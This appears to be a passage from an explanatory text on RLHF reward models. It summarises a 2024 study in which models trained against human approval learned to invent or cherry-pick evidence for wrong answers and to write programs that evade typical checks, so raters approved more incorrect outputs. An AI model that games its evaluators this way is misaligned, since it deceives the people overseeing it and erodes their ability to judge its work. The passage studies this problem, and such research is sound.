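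Ensembles work when their members make different mistakes. Random label flips have this effect because each network fits the noise a little differently. But if most raters favour long answers, all five reward models will learn to score long answers higher, and neither the lowest score nor the variance will reveal this bias.

### When raters approve more wrong answers

In the summarisation study, raters could see that heavily optimised summaries were worse. Raters can't catch such a decline if the policy learns to exploit weaknesses they share with the reward model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on tasks with known answers. One model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs. Both had about 7 billion parameters and were trained with SFT, then PPO.

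The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, without telling them whether each output came from the model before or after RLHF. The judges had three minutes per answer and ten per program. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
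|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements made without a time limit | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

After RLHF, people approved more of the outputs, but the share of correct ones barely rose. In the first row, people ended up judging correctness less accurately than if they had guessed. Without being told to mislead, the models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers, and to write programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually check for.

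Raters also became more confident when they approved wrong outputs. Wen and colleagues warn against reading the stated confidence as a probability, because the raters' bonuses discouraged them from choosing 50%. Even so, the increase suggests that filtering labels by confidence would not have removed these mistakes.

The time limits probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which is more than most people can read in three minutes. But the reward model in the first row learned from people who judged without a time limit, and training on it still produced answers that misled raters who had one. Careful labels may not prevent this if the people who later check the model have less time.

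The programming experiment shows that a reward can agree well with raters and still have this problem. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they simulated one. In a pilot study, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the reward was 1 for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's judgements. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49, so by the usual standard of predicting raters, the two easy tests were a better reward than actual correctness. Only the full set of tests, about 34 per problem, showed that the programs had hardly improved.
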